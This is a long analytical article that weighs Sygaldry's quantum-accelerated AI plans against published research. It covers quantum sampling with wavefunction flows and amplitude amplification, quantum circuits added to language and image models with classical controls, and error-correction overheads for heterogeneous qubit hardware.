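∂Ψ/∂t = −½ [∇·(vΨ) + v·∇Ψ].

This equation is linear in Ψ and keeps the total probability at 1, as any quantum evolution must. If the velocity is also the gradient (the uphill slope) of a single function V, called the potential, the equation can be written as

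i ∂Ψ/∂t = HΨ, with H = i[K, V] = i(KV − VK).

That is the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of motion in quantum mechanics. H is the Hamiltonian, the operator that determines how the state changes. K is −½∇², the standard operator for kinetic energy, and V multiplies the state at each point by the potential there. Layden and colleagues call this evolution a wavefunction flow.

A one-dimensional example shows that the Schrödinger equation produces the same distribution as the flow model. If V = x²/2, the velocity is x, so every point moves away from the origin at a speed equal to its distance from it. After a time of about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), every point is twice as far out. The solution of the Schrödinger equation at that time is Ψ(x) = Ψ₀(x/2)/√2. Its square is p₀(x/2)/2, which is the original bell curve at twice the width and half the height.

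The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train the flow model on ordinary computers.
2. Prepare the state √p₀ on the quantum computer. For a Gaussian this is easy, because the state splits into one simple piece per coordinate.
3. Divide the evolution under i[K, V] into short time steps. In each one, apply K and V alternately, four times each, with signs chosen so that their separate effects cancel and only the effect of KV − VK remains.
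4. The result is approximately √p_T, the qsample of the distribution the model has learned.

Step 3 alternates K and V operations in an order that produces a change neither makes directly, much as a driver moves a car sideways into a parking space by alternating steering and reversing. The K operations take little computation, since they need little more than a quantum Fourier transform. The V operations take much more. For each one, the quantum computer has to run the trained network on all grid points in superposition, turn the result into a phase, and run the network backwards to clear its workspace. This adds up to eight runs of the network per time step.

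The method doesn't need QRAM, because the circuit computes the potential instead of looking it up. But the circuit has to include all the network's arithmetic, so a large model needs a large circuit.

A grid with N points along each of d dimensions takes d·log₂N qubits, or 40 qubits for 8 dimensions and 32 points, plus the workspace. The number of time steps is a bigger concern. Layden and colleagues' bound on it grows as d⁶, apart from factors for accuracy and smoothness, so doubling the dimensions multiplies the bound by 64. For a small color image with 3,072 values, d⁶ is about 10²¹. Because this is an upper bound, the real requirement may be much lower. In Kodama and colleagues' small tests, one part of the error grew as d^1.5, compared with a theoretical limit of d².

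### Amplifying rare outcomes

Once a quantum computer can prepare a qsample, it can apply amplitude amplification, a procedure for finding rare outcomes. Suppose a fraction p of the samples has some property of interest. The qsample is then a combination of a common part and a rare part,

cos θ |common⟩ + sin θ |rare⟩, where sin²θ = p.

One can picture it as an arrow at a small angle θ above a horizontal "common" axis. Each round of amplification turns the arrow in two moves. A marking circuit first reverses the sign of the rare part, which flips the arrow from θ to −θ. A second operation then reflects the arrow about its original direction, which takes it from −θ to 3θ. Every further round adds another 2θ. After n rounds the angle is (2n + 1)θ, and a measurement gives a rare outcome with probability

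P(n) = sin²((2n + 1)θ).

The reflection runs the preparation circuit once backwards and once forwards. With the initial preparation, n rounds therefore use 2n + 1 preparations.

If p is 1 percent, θ is about 5.7 degrees. Seven rounds turn the arrow to 86 degrees, so 15 preparations give a rare outcome with a probability of 99.5 percent. Rejection sampling, which generates ordinary samples and discards the common ones, takes 100 preparations on average. Stopping the quantum procedure after five rounds and starting again if it fails takes slightly fewer preparations than running all seven, 13.8 on average. For small p, the lowest achievable average is about 1.38/√p, so a one-in-a-million outcome would take about 1,380 preparations rather than a million. The user needs a rough idea of p, because too many rounds turn the arrow too far. With p at 1 percent, 15 rounds would reduce the probability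 of success to about 0.1 percent.

A related procedure, amplitude estimation, measures the angle θ to find p or the average of some quantity over the distribution. For an error of ε, it needs about 1/ε preparations, while ordinary sampling needs about 1/ε² samples. For an error of 0.001, that is roughly a thousand preparations instead of a million samples. Layden and colleagues proved a version of this result for flow models. But the grid and the time steps add their own errors, so on any given grid the advantage disappears beyond a certain precision.

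Both procedures offer a quadratic speedup in the number of preparations, which is not the same as running time. The 1,380 preparations in the example have to run one after another on the same qubits, while GPUs can generate a million samples in parallel. *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of another quadratic speedup in sampling, based on quantum walks. That analysis concluded that a practical gain in running time would be extremely hard to achieve on realistic hardware.

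### Testing the method without a quantum computer

Kodama and colleagues ran all their tests on ordinary computers. The direct way to simulate the quantum state is to store the amplitude at every grid point, which soon becomes impractical as dimensions are added. With 32 points per dimension, eight dimensions need 1.1 trillion amplitudes, or about 18 terabytes.

The group therefore used a tensor network, a compressed description of a quantum state that is efficient when the state has simple structure. With two coordinates, for example, a table of 32 by 32 numbers has 1,024 entries, but if every entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, 64 numbers are enough to rebuild it. A sum of D such tables takes 64D numbers. For more coordinates, the group used a matrix product state, a chain with one small block of numbers per coordinate. With d coordinates and N grid points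 along each, its size grows as d·N·D², while the full grid grows as Nᵈ. D, the bond dimension, is small when the coordinates depend on each other only in simple ways.

The main test distributions were Gaussian mixtures, which consist of several round clusters. Kodama and colleagues placed two clusters on each coordinate axis, one on either side of the center, so the eight-dimensional version has 16. For that version, they report about 10⁷ times less storage than the full grid and at least 10³ times less computing time. The storage figure roughly matches a direct count. With a bond dimension of 32, the largest they allowed in eight dimensions, the chain holds about 200,000 numbers, some five million times fewer than the grid.

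The time figure is less certain because nobody could run the full grid at eight dimensions. The group timed it at three, four and five dimensions, where the largest runs took about 10,000 seconds, and extrapolated to eight. Below about four dimensions, the full grid was faster.

These savings are the difference between two ways of simulating a quantum calculation on a classical computer, so they don't show how a quantum computer would compare with a GPU. An ordinary flow sampler doesn't need a grid. It follows one point at a time, so in eight dimensions it tracks eight numbers.

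The paper compares the accuracy of the simulated wavefunction flow with that of an ordinary sampler by measuring the distance between generated samples and true ones, averaged over 128 random directions. In the main results, the wavefunction flow was at least as accurate as the ordinary sampler in six of the seven cases from two to eight dimensions. At eight dimensions, its distance was 0.100, compared with 0.094 for the ordinary sampler and 0.060 between two sets of true samples. But each figure is the best of many settings, with at most three runs per setting, which favors lucky results.

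A more careful check in the supplement used ten runs per setting and a learned potential instead of an exact formula. The ordinary sampler did better in all four cases, from two to five dimensions, and the wavefunction flow's distance was 1.7 to 2 times as large. The main text describes this check as confirming the ordering, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The check used fewer samples, so its distances aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but its ranking of the two methods is clear.

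The largest test had 32 dimensions, for which a full grid would need about 10⁴⁸ points. The group trained the potential directly as a tensor network with 64,000 parameters. The final distance was 0.031, compared with 0.025 for the ordinary flow driven by the same kind of potential. The bond dimension stayed between 7 and 11, no higher than in the eight-dimensional test.

Running the simulation at this size is impressive, but the low bond dimension also shows that the target is simple. Kodama and colleagues acknowledge that widely separated clusters on the axes become relatively simpler as dimensions are added. When the coordinates are correlated, the bond dimension rises well above these values. Real data contain many such correlations; for example, neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colors. Even 32 dimensions is small for image generation, where Wang and colleagues'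 smallest model had 1,024.

### The rare-event result

The group then tested amplitude amplification on the eight-dimensional mixture. It defined a rare event as a point more than four standard deviations (4 sigma) from the center of its nearest cluster. The exact fraction of such points is 4.24 percent, compared with about 1 in 16,000 in one dimension, because deviations in all eight dimensions add to the distance.

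With 500 preparations, the ordinary sampler found 42 rare points and the amplified wavefunction flow found 104, or 2.5 times as many. The formula for P(n) gives the second number if the rare fraction is about 8.9 percent, which makes θ 17.4 degrees. One round turns the arrow to 52 degrees, where the chance of success is 62 percent. Each attempt uses three preparations, so a rare point takes 4.8 preparations on average, and 500 preparations yield 104.

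The 42 points from the ordinary sampler are 8.4 percent of 500, about twice the exact fraction of 4.24 percent. According to the Methods section, the calculation uses the rare fraction found in each method's own 40,000 samples instead of the exact fraction. Both methods run on the same learned potential, and both put about twice as much probability in the tail as the real distribution has. Errors in the learned potential are a likely cause.

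The excess grows further out. At 5 and 6 sigma, Kodama and colleagues report savings of 5.9 and 7.8 times. Since the average cost is 1.38/√p with amplification and 1/p without, one can work backwards from each saving to the fraction p behind it, assuming that the two methods have similar tails:

| Threshold | Exact rare fraction | Reported saving | Rare fraction in the simulated samples | Saving with the exact fraction |
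|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sigma | 4.24% | 2.5 times | 8.4% to 8.9% | 3.5 times |
| 5 sigma | 0.16% | 5.9 times | about 1.5% | about 18 times |
| 6 sigma | 0.002% | 7.8 times | about 0.9% | about 170 times |

Amplification would thus have looked much better with a perfect model, because the quantum advantage grows as events become rarer. But the table also shows that the simulated distribution has roughly 500 times too much probability in the tail at 6 sigma, so nearly all the "rare events" there are model errors. Amplification finds them faster without making them more realistic. Kodama and colleagues argue that the tail's survival validates their method, since compression could easily have removed it. The test shows that the model still produces events in the tail, but not that it gives them the right probability.

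The group also used a formula for the quantum part of the test, calculating the outcomes that perfect amplification would give instead of simulating a circuit that performs it. The close match with the 1/√p law therefore mostly confirms that the group applied the formula correctly.

Rejection sampling is also a weak baseline. For this mixture, a short classical program could pick a cluster at random and draw a point beyond 4 sigma directly. That is rarely possible for real distributions, but classical methods that steer sampling toward the region of interest are often more efficient than rejection sampling.

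Amplification also requires a rule, fixed in advance, for recognizing a rare event. Here the rule uses distance from known cluster centers. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a different quantum algorithm for events that nobody can describe beforehand in *Quantum enhanced rare event discovery and sampling*.

### From a simulated state to a circuit

To run on real hardware, a wavefunction flow has to be compiled into a sequence of quantum gates. Kodama and colleagues did not do this, but they estimate how the number of gates would grow with the number of dimensions, d. Their runs suggest that, for these mixtures, the potential's bond dimension rises in proportion to d. If it does, the bound on the number of gates grows as d⁹ for a fixed grid, and as d¹⁰ if the grid also becomes finer as the theory requires. Doubling the number of dimensions would then multiply the bound by roughly 500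 to 1,000. This polynomial growth is far slower than the exponential growth of the full grid, but still steep.

Che and af Klinteberg (2026), of Mälardalen University in Sweden, have since built small circuits for wavefunction flows. In *An Efficient Quantum Circuit for Flow Model Execution Using Quantum Neural Networks*, they simulated these circuits gate by gate on a GPU, with 16 grid points in one dimension and 8 by 8 in two. The final distributions matched those of ordinary flow models, with local errors of at most 2.2 percent of the peak. This is independent evidence that the mathematics carries over to circuits. But the flow ran for only 0.02 units of time in these tests, while a complete flow usually takes 1.

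They also compared two ways of supplying the potential to the circuit. A lookup table for 32 grid points took 39,424 CNOT gates (a standard two-qubit operation), while a small quantum circuit trained to imitate the table took 1,680. Part of this difference comes from the way the table was built, since designs with a few spare qubits need far fewer gates. Even with the trained circuit, the V operations alone would need about 1.3 million CNOT gates for a single dimension, assuming 200 time steps, two V operations per step (as in the shorter formula they describe) and two uses of the circuit per V operation.

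Che and af Klinteberg find that the trained circuit's gate count grows only in proportion to the number of qubits if its depth stays fixed. But the training procedure compares the circuit's output with the correct value at every grid point. The eight-dimensional mixture would have 1.1 trillion points, so the approach would need a different kind of training to handle even a problem the size of Sygaldry's test.

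### A task that could qualify as a quantum advantage

Kodama and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are "squarely in the dequantizable regime", meaning that classical algorithms like Tang's could match the quantum method. This is because the tensor network that makes the simulation possible also gives an ordinary computer a compact description of the final state. If the computer can hold that description, and the question about the state is also simple, it can calculate the answer directly, without sampling or amplification.

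According to Kodama and colleagues, this works only if the state, the potential and the readout (the quantity the user wants to know) are all simple. A quantum advantage needs at least one of them to be complicated. Making the potential complicated is unattractive because the number of quantum gates in their construction grows with the square of the potential's bond dimension. They suggest a complicated readout, one that a circuit can compute quickly for any single sample but that has no compact tensor-network description.

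Their examples are a "verifier" (a program that scores a sample) and an acceptance test defined by an external circuit. Suppose a model proposes protein structures and a separate program decides whether each would bind to a given target. If one proposal in 10,000 passes, rejection sampling needs 10,000 proposals on average, while amplification needs about 138 preparations. The shortcut through tensor networks would fail because the answer depends on running the test. Layden and colleagues list similar uses in chemistry, such as finding molecules that bind to several proteins at once.

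This is a sensible place to look for an advantage. Many AI developers already generate multiple candidates and keep those that pass a check. But so far it is only a proposal: Kodama and colleagues did not test such a readout, and the lack of a compact description would not rule out every classical method. The quantum computer would also have to run the verifier as part of its circuit in every round of amplification. If the verifier is a large neural network, that could take more computation than the wavefunction flow itself.

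The advantage would still be quadratic. Classical computers already draw individual samples from trained flow models efficiently, which leaves little room for an exponential speedup in producing them.

### How this compares with faster training and inference

The method doesn't help with training, because it starts from a model already trained on ordinary computers. It also doesn't help with generating a single image, because one preparation and measurement gives one sample, as one run of the classical model does, and the quantum version has to run the network eight times in every time step.

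Applying the method to chatbots is even further off. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and picking one from those probabilities takes almost no work. There is no rare outcome to amplify at that point. Amplification could in principle search complete answers for one that passes a test, but a wavefunction flow requires continuous coordinates and a smooth potential, while text consists of discrete tokens. Kodama and colleagues note that researchers are beginning to use flow and diffusion models for language, which might eventually make the method usable for chatbots.

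The paper is closer to some of Sygaldry's more modest statements. The Quantum Insider reported in April that the company was developing quantum algorithms that plug into the tools AI researchers already use. A wavefunction flow partly fits that description because it uses a potential learned with a standard training method. But many flow models learn the velocity directly and have no explicit potential, so their developers would have to retrain them in a different form. Layden and colleagues expect their simulation could also handle a general velocity, but they analyzed only the version with a potential.

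TNW described Sygaldry's aim as speeding up the AI algorithms that are hardest to run efficiently on classical hardware. Estimating rare probabilities from a trained generative model is a plausible target, but it is a small part of what AI data centers do, and the speedup is quadratic. Sygaldry would need a different algorithm to make training and inference exponentially faster, and it has not published one.

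## Building AI models that contain quantum circuits

Besides speeding up existing algorithms, Sygaldry plans to invent "quantum-native" AI models, designed for quantum hardware from the start. It has not published such a model, and its job advertisements come closest to describing one. The advertisement for *Applied AI Scientist, Technology Partnerships (Senior/Principal)* mentions "quantum-native generative modeling" and says that much of the team's work currently runs on classical hardware at small scale but is meant to carry over to quantum processors. The *Research Scientist* advertisement gives the goal as defining a "Quantum AI" that is broader than quantum machine learning.

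Other researchers have built AI models with quantum parts, and their experiments give some idea of what Sygaldry would have to demonstrate. A common design puts a parameterized quantum circuit, a short quantum program with adjustable settings, inside an ordinary neural network. Sygaldry may choose a different design because it is planning for fault-tolerant machines, while most of these circuits are small enough to run on today's error-prone ones.

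### How a circuit fits into a neural network

A neural network passes lists of numbers from layer to layer. A parameterized quantum circuit can act as a layer, taking in one list and returning another. Each input number usually sets the angle by which the circuit rotates a qubit. The circuit then applies more rotations, whose angles are adjusted during training, and two-qubit gates that entangle the qubits, so that their states can no longer be described separately. The computer then measures the qubits, counting a 0 as +1 and a 1 as −1. It repeats the circuit many times and passes the averages, which lie between −1 and 1, to the next layer.

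With one qubit, one data value x and one trainable angle θ, the average is

cos(x + θ).

To improve θ, training needs the slope of this output, meaning how much it changes when θ changes slightly. On a quantum computer, one can run the circuit with θ a quarter turn higher and a quarter turn lower, and halve the difference:

½ [cos(x + θ + π/2) − cos(x + θ − π/2)] = −sin(x + θ).

This method, the parameter-shift rule, gives the exact slope apart from measurement error. But a circuit with a thousand trainable angles needs two thousand sets of runs for every training example, while an ordinary computer finds all the slopes of a neural network in a single backward pass. Researchers therefore often train small circuits on a simulator.

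The length of the lists is another difficulty. Qwen3-30B, an open language model, represents each token by 2,048 numbers. Entering them as angles, two per qubit, would take 1,024 qubits. Amplitudes would take only 11 qubits, but loading them would be as slow as it is for HHL.

### Why large circuits are hard to train

Training follows the slope of the loss function downhill, so it stalls where the slope is almost zero. In many parameterized circuits, the typical slope shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. Researchers call this a barren plateau. *A Review of Barren Plateaus in Variational Quantum Computing* (Larocca, Thanasilp and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a key obstacle for the field.

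A simple example shows the effect. Suppose a circuit rotates each of n qubits by its own angle, and its output is the product of the n measurement results. The average output is

cos θ₁ · cos θ₂ · … · cos θₙ.

A product of many numbers smaller than 1 is tiny, and so is its slope. For random angles, the typical slope is 1/√(2ⁿ), or about 0.03 for 10 qubits and 0.00000003 for 50. Because measurement error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, detecting the slope at 50 qubits would take about 10¹⁵ runs. At a million runs per second, measuring one slope would take 36 years. Error correction would not help, because the slope is just as small on a perfect machine.

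*Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general explanation. The output of such a circuit measures how closely two directions align in a space whose dimension grows exponentially with the number of qubits. In a space that large, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

Restricting the circuit can remove the plateau. In the example, measuring only the first qubit gives cos θ₁, whose slope doesn't depend on n, but a classical computer can then ignore the other qubits. Cerezo and colleagues found that the restrictions in widely used methods of avoiding barren plateaus also keep the slope large by confining the calculation to a space small enough to simulate classically, sometimes using initial data from a quantum computer.

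They do not prove that this happens for every circuit. As *Barren Plateaus Beyond Observable Concentration* (2026) points out, a barren plateau describes typical random settings, so a well-chosen starting point may still have a usable slope. Cerezo and colleagues also suggest that circuits modeled on fault-tolerant algorithms might be both trainable and hard to simulate, which is the possibility that matters most for Sygaldry. However, they describe their one explicit example of a circuit with both properties as highly contrived.

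### Quantum circuits in language models

*Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes adding quantum circuits to Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, or weights. Most of the researchers work at Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company.

They chose one layer, where the model represents each token by 4,096 numbers, and split these into 1,024 groups of four. Two qubits have four amplitudes, so each group fits on two qubits. A quantum gate rotates the four amplitudes like an arrow in four-dimensional space. Such a rotation has six adjustable numbers, which makes 6,144 for the whole layer. The "Cayley" in the title refers to the formula

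Q = (I − K/2)(I + K/2)⁻¹,

which turns a table K, built from any six numbers, into a valid rotation Q, so training can adjust the six numbers freely. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Measurement reveals only the size of each amplitude, so the program copies the signs from the input.

The group trained the rotations on ordinary computers and left the rest of the model unchanged. It then measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 8.877 to 8.752, or 1.4 percent. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, rose only from 69.3 to 69.5 percent. The paper highlights two MMLU questions that the original model got wrong and the altered one got right, but two selected questions are much weaker evidence than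 the overall score. Adding rotations in 192 places lowered perplexity by 5.45 percent but made the model worse on reasoning tests.

The perplexity figures come from ordinary computers because the full test would have taken far too long on quantum hardware. The group used a 156-qubit IBM machine to check that the trained circuits run and that the model still answers the two questions correctly. One sequence took 4 hours and 24 minutes, or about three minutes per token. An ordinary chip can do the same rotations in a tiny fraction of a second, with about 16,000 multiplications per token. Aizpurua and colleagues acknowledge that classical computers can simulate these circuits, and present the run as a demonstration of feasibility.

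The 1.4 percent gain may have nothing to do with quantum circuits. Wikipedia supplied 22 percent of the text used to train the rotations, and the test was also based on Wikipedia. The original model received no such extra training. The group also didn't test Llama with a classical module of about 6,000 parameters. The classical module it did test on Llama, an unrestricted matrix, reached a lower perplexity of 8.585 but had 16.8 million parameters.

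The paper's data on a smaller model, SmolLM2, allow a fairer comparison. The researchers compressed this model, which raised its perplexity from 24.10 to 35.31, and then tried to recover the loss with added modules. Some were rotations that a quantum computer could perform, and others were plain matrices. These are the pairs whose sizes differ by less than 10 percent:

| Rotations: parameters | Rotations: perplexity | Plain matrices: parameters | Plain matrices: perplexity |
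|---|---|---|---|
| 948,000 | 34.01 | 1.01 million | 33.79 |
| 1.96 million | 33.50 | 2.02 million | 33.25 |
| 3.98 million | 32.88 | 4.04 million | 32.47 |
| 8.66 million | 32.14 | 8.09 million | 31.37 |
| 39.8 million | 29.94 | 41.8 million | 28.83 |
| 110.0 million | 30.05 | 104.3 million | 27.57 |

The plain matrices did better in every pair, including the two in which they had fewer parameters.

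Aizpurua and colleagues expect the real benefit to come from larger circuits. A 10-qubit circuit with about 2,000 angles can perform a rotation that would otherwise take about 524,000 numbers to specify. But a classical computer could store the same 2,000 angles and simulate the circuit, since 10 qubits have only 1,024 amplitudes. The benefit therefore depends on circuits too large to simulate, where barren plateaus become a concern. Current hardware is also far too noisy. With three qubits per group instead of two, simulated noise like that of the IBM machine raised SmolLM2's perplexity from about 34 to 1,189.

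A follow-up from Multiverse in November has much better controls. Amoussou, Aizpurua and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks*, removed an entire layer from Qwen3-30B and trained a quantum module to replace it. The module divides each token's 2,048 numbers among 32 circuits of eight qubits. A classical readout, which holds 90 percent of the module's 145,281 parameters, then combines the measurement results. For a layer the model depends on heavily, the results on WikiText were:

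| Version of the model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original | 8.67 |
| Layer deleted | 11.94 |
| Module without circuits or readout | 12.79 |
| Full quantum module | 9.31 |
| Classical network of about the same size | 9.01 |

The quantum module recovers most of what the model lost, but the classical network recovers more. Perplexity was 2.9 to 6.7 percent lower with the classical network than with the quantum module in all nine combinations of three training runs and three sets of text.

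Amoussou and colleagues then tested three weakened versions of the circuits: one with the entangling gates switched off, one frozen at its starting values and one frozen at random angles. All three did better than the full module, with perplexities of 8.99 to 9.08 against 9.23 in the matching run. Most of these controls were single runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain. But there is no evidence here that the benefit depends on training or entangling the circuits, since a fixed nonlinear function followed by a trained readout was enough to produce it.

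In the paper's most striking result, one such module replaces eight less important layers, or 16 percent of the model's parameters, while perplexity stays within about 1 percent of the original. This is weak evidence of quantum compression, because deleting the eight layers alone saves the same 16 percent, and a module without circuits or readout comes within 1 to 3 percent of the full one.

### Quantum circuits in image generators

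Kim and Yoo (2026), in *Quantum Circuits in Diffusion Models*, put simulated eight-qubit circuits into image generators with about 23 million parameters. The module they added summarizes the image's features in eight numbers, passes these through a small core, and uses the result to strengthen or weaken each feature. The versions of the model differ only in this core. Kim and Yoo scored the images by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better.

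On handwritten digits, a classical core with 144 parameters scored 14.59. Two quantum cores came close with 4.5 to 9 times fewer parameters, scoring 14.52 with 32 and 14.80 with 16. This comparison overstates the quantum cores' advantage, because the classical core was larger than necessary. With 32 parameters it scored 14.67, almost the same as with 144, and with 16 it scored 15.18.

The quantum cores did slightly better in both equal-size comparisons on digits and in two more on small color photographs. But the gaps were small compared with the variation between batches of images, and Kim and Yoo did not test them for statistical significance. The digit test also reveals little about differences between the cores, because the generator scored 14.79 with no added module.

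The module made more difference in a score-based model, a related type of generator. The 144-parameter classical core improved the score from 23.73 to 19.07, while both quantum cores scored about 24.5, worse than with no module. The quantum cores did poorly because they took the generator's very large internal numbers as rotation angles, typically around 1,000 radians, or 159 full turns. A qubit's rotation repeats with every full turn, so the output no longer reflected how large the numbers were.

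Squeezing the numbers into a single turn improved the quantum cores to 16.25 and 20.27 and the classical core to 16.62. A quantum core scored best, but Kim and Yoo trained each version only once and ran their equal-size classical controls only on the other type of generator.

### Choosing the right control

To tell whether a benefit comes from the quantum circuit or from adding any small module, researchers should replace the circuit with a classical module with the same parameter count, position and training. They need to train each version several times because results vary with the random starting values. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026), a study of stock ranking, adds two useful controls: the same circuit without training, and no circuit at all. The classical module also needs fair initial settings, since a common default in that study would have shrunk its output about a thousandfold.

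Experiments with equal-size or similar controls have had mixed results. Chen (2026), in *Investigating Quantum-Embedded Transformers on Classical Datasets for Cross-Modality Classification*, found no reliable difference between quantum and classical modules on a breast cancer data set. *Quantum Entangled Multimodal Fusion Networks (QEMFN)* (2026) reports a quantum advantage in matching images with text. A 96-parameter quantum circuit ranked the correct match first 62.7 percent of the time, compared with 60.4 percent for a classical network with the same number of parameters.

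If that result holds up, it shows better quality per parameter, not faster or cheaper computation. A circuit can be a useful mathematical function even when a GPU is the best machine to run it on. *SQUARE* (2026), for example, bases a small add-on to a language model on a quantum circuit, but the trained add-on needs no quantum hardware. To give customers a reason to run it on Sygaldry's servers, a quantum-native model would have to outperform classical models at something useful and use circuits that are trainable but too large for GPUs to simulate.

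Saving parameters has little value by itself. The 6,144 numbers added to Llama take up only about 49 kilobytes at eight bytes each. Kim and Yoo note that their quantum cores took more computation to simulate than the larger classical core they replaced. On a real quantum computer, the module in Qwen3-30B needs three jobs per token, each lasting about a minute and a half. Amoussou and colleagues estimate that the WikiText test alone would require around a million such jobs, which would occupy the quantum computer for nearly three years.

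## Combining several kinds of qubit in one error-corrected machine

Most of the quantum AI methods described so far have run only in simulation or on small, error-prone processors. Sygaldry plans to run its algorithms on a fault-tolerant machine built from several types of qubit. On its home page, *Quantum-Accelerated AI*, the company argues that each type has different strengths and weaknesses, so using different types for memory, processing and connections gives designers more options. It calls this approach the only way to reach the cost, scale and speed that advanced AI needs.

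Sygaldry adds that the approach "just hasn't been done in quantum". That is fair for finished machines. DARPA, the US military's research agency, writes in its call for research proposals, *Heterogeneous Architectures for Quantum (HARQ)* (2025), that the fragility of quantum information has so far prevented efficient links between different types of qubit. But physicists have published designs for such machines for years, and outsiders can use them to check much of Sygaldry's reasoning.

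### What Sygaldry has disclosed

Sygaldry's public statements don't name the qubit types it will use. The Quantum Insider mentioned superconducting, trapped-ion and photonic qubits in 2025, but only as examples of existing types. The account in which light connects superconducting circuits or neutral atoms comes from Kim, an investor.

Sygaldry's job advertisements narrow the possibilities a little. The company wants an experimental quantum physicist with experience in atomic and optical, solid-state or superconducting systems, whose work would include building optical or cryogenic (very cold) equipment. It also wants a quantum error correction theorist to design schemes that span several types of qubit. According to listings on Quantum Careers, it was seeking a manager in November to lead work on atomic, molecular and optical theory, and its December internship favors students who know optics,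 cryogenics or vacuum systems. Judging from these listings, the machine will probably use atoms or ions in a vacuum and may also use superconducting circuits, though the company has not announced this.

The job advertisements also suggest that the work is at an early stage. The day after announcing its financing, Sygaldry advertised for someone to run its quantum hardware laboratory (*Lab Manager*, 2026). The duties in the November listing on Quantum Careers include evaluating system architectures under realistic noise and checking device models against experiments. Interns may design optical, mechanical or electronic subsystems. These duties suggest that the company is still comparing designs and testing components. None of the advertisements mentions a working logical qubit, though a company might not disclose one.

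### What each type does well

A superconducting qubit is an electrical circuit on a chip. A trapped ion is a charged atom that electric fields hold in place, and a neutral atom is an uncharged one that laser beams hold. A photonic qubit is a single particle of light. In *Heterogeneous Architectures for Quantum (HARQ)*, the slides for a DARPA briefing, Cohen (2025) rated these four and two other kinds of qubit on memory, processing and communication, and found none ideal for all three.

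The table gives approximate figures for recent hardware. Coherence time is how long a qubit keeps its state.

| | Superconducting circuits | Trapped ions | Neutral atoms | Photons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a two-qubit gate | 20 to 100 nanoseconds | 10 microseconds to 1 millisecond | Under 1 microsecond, plus time to move the atoms | No fixed time; many gates succeed only by chance |
| Coherence time | 0.1 to 1 millisecond | Seconds to minutes, or longer | Seconds | Limited by loss: half the photons are gone after about 15 km of good fiber |
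| Error per two-qubit gate | 0.1 to 0.4% | 0.01 to 0.1% | 0.3 to 0.5% | About 0.8% in a 2025 test, not counting lost photons |
| Connectivity | Neighbors on the chip | Any pair within a module | Flexible, because lasers can move the atoms | Anywhere a fiber or light channel leads |
| Cooling | Refrigerator at about 0.01 degrees above absolute zero | Lasers cool the ions in a vacuum | Lasers cool the atoms in a vacuum | Detectors at a few degrees above absolute zero |

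Neutral atoms have gates almost as fast as those of superconducting circuits, but error correction also requires measurements, which are slow for atoms. Mundada, Khindanov and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous architectures enable a 138x reduction in physical qubit requirements*, put a full round of error checks at about 1 microsecond for superconducting qubits and 100 microseconds to 1 millisecond for an atomic memory. But ions and neutral atoms can keep a state for roughly ten seconds, about ten million times as long as a superconducting error-correction cycle. Rare-earth ions embedded in crystals have kept one for more than 13 hours.

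One obvious way to divide the work is to calculate with superconducting circuits, store data in atoms or crystals, and connect the two with light. How many physical qubits this saves depends on error correction, because a more reliable memory needs fewer of them for each logical qubit.

### How many physical qubits make a logical qubit

The surface code, the most thoroughly studied error-correcting code, arranges qubits on a square grid. About half of them hold the data. The others repeatedly check neighboring data qubits for errors. The code distance, d, is the smallest number of errors that can change the logical qubit without any check noticing. A code of distance d has d² data qubits and d² − 1 check qubits, which makes

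2d² − 1

physical qubits in total. The probability of a logical error in each round of checks is approximately

P ≈ 0.03 · (p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2).

Here p is the error rate of the physical qubits and p_th is the threshold, the rate below which adding physical qubits improves the logical qubit. Mundada and colleagues assume an error rate of 0.05 percent for a superconducting processor, a threshold of 0.6 percent and a distance of 15. The ratio p/p_th is then 1/12 and the exponent is 8, so P is about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. Each logical qubit needs 2 · 15² − 1 = 449 physical qubits.

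With a million rounds of checks per second, that logical qubit would have an error about every four hours, and a machine with 1,000 of them would have an error about every 14 seconds. Longer calculations need a larger distance. At distance 25, which takes 1,249 physical qubits per logical one, a machine with 1,000 logical qubits would run for about 40 days between errors.

The physical error rate has a large effect on the overhead. The formula gives these distances for roughly the same logical error rate:

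| Physical error rate | Code distance | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Logical errors per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9 | 161 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.05% | 15 | 449 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.1% | 21 | 881 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.3% | 57 | 6,497 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The first row corresponds to the atomic memory that Mundada and colleagues assume, and the second to their superconducting processor. Storing a logical qubit in the memory takes about a third as many physical qubits as storing it in the processor. The memory also runs far fewer rounds per second, so it has fewer chances to fail in a given time.

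Experiments are well short of these numbers. In December 2024 Google reported a distance-7 logical qubit made from 101 superconducting qubits on its Willow chip. It had an error in 0.143 percent of rounds. Each increase of two in the distance divided the error rate by 2.14, compared with 12 in Mundada and colleagues' example. If Willow's factor of 2.14 stayed the same in larger codes, a logical error rate of 7 × 10⁻¹¹ would require distance 51 and about 5,200 physical qubits.

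In November 2025, a group led by Harvard physicists published a demonstration of the main elements of a fault-tolerant processor, using up to 448 neutral atoms. The same month, Quantinuum reported 48 error-corrected logical qubits on Helios, its 98-qubit trapped-ion machine. Its encoding needs only about two physical qubits for each logical one, but it provides much less protection than the codes in the table.

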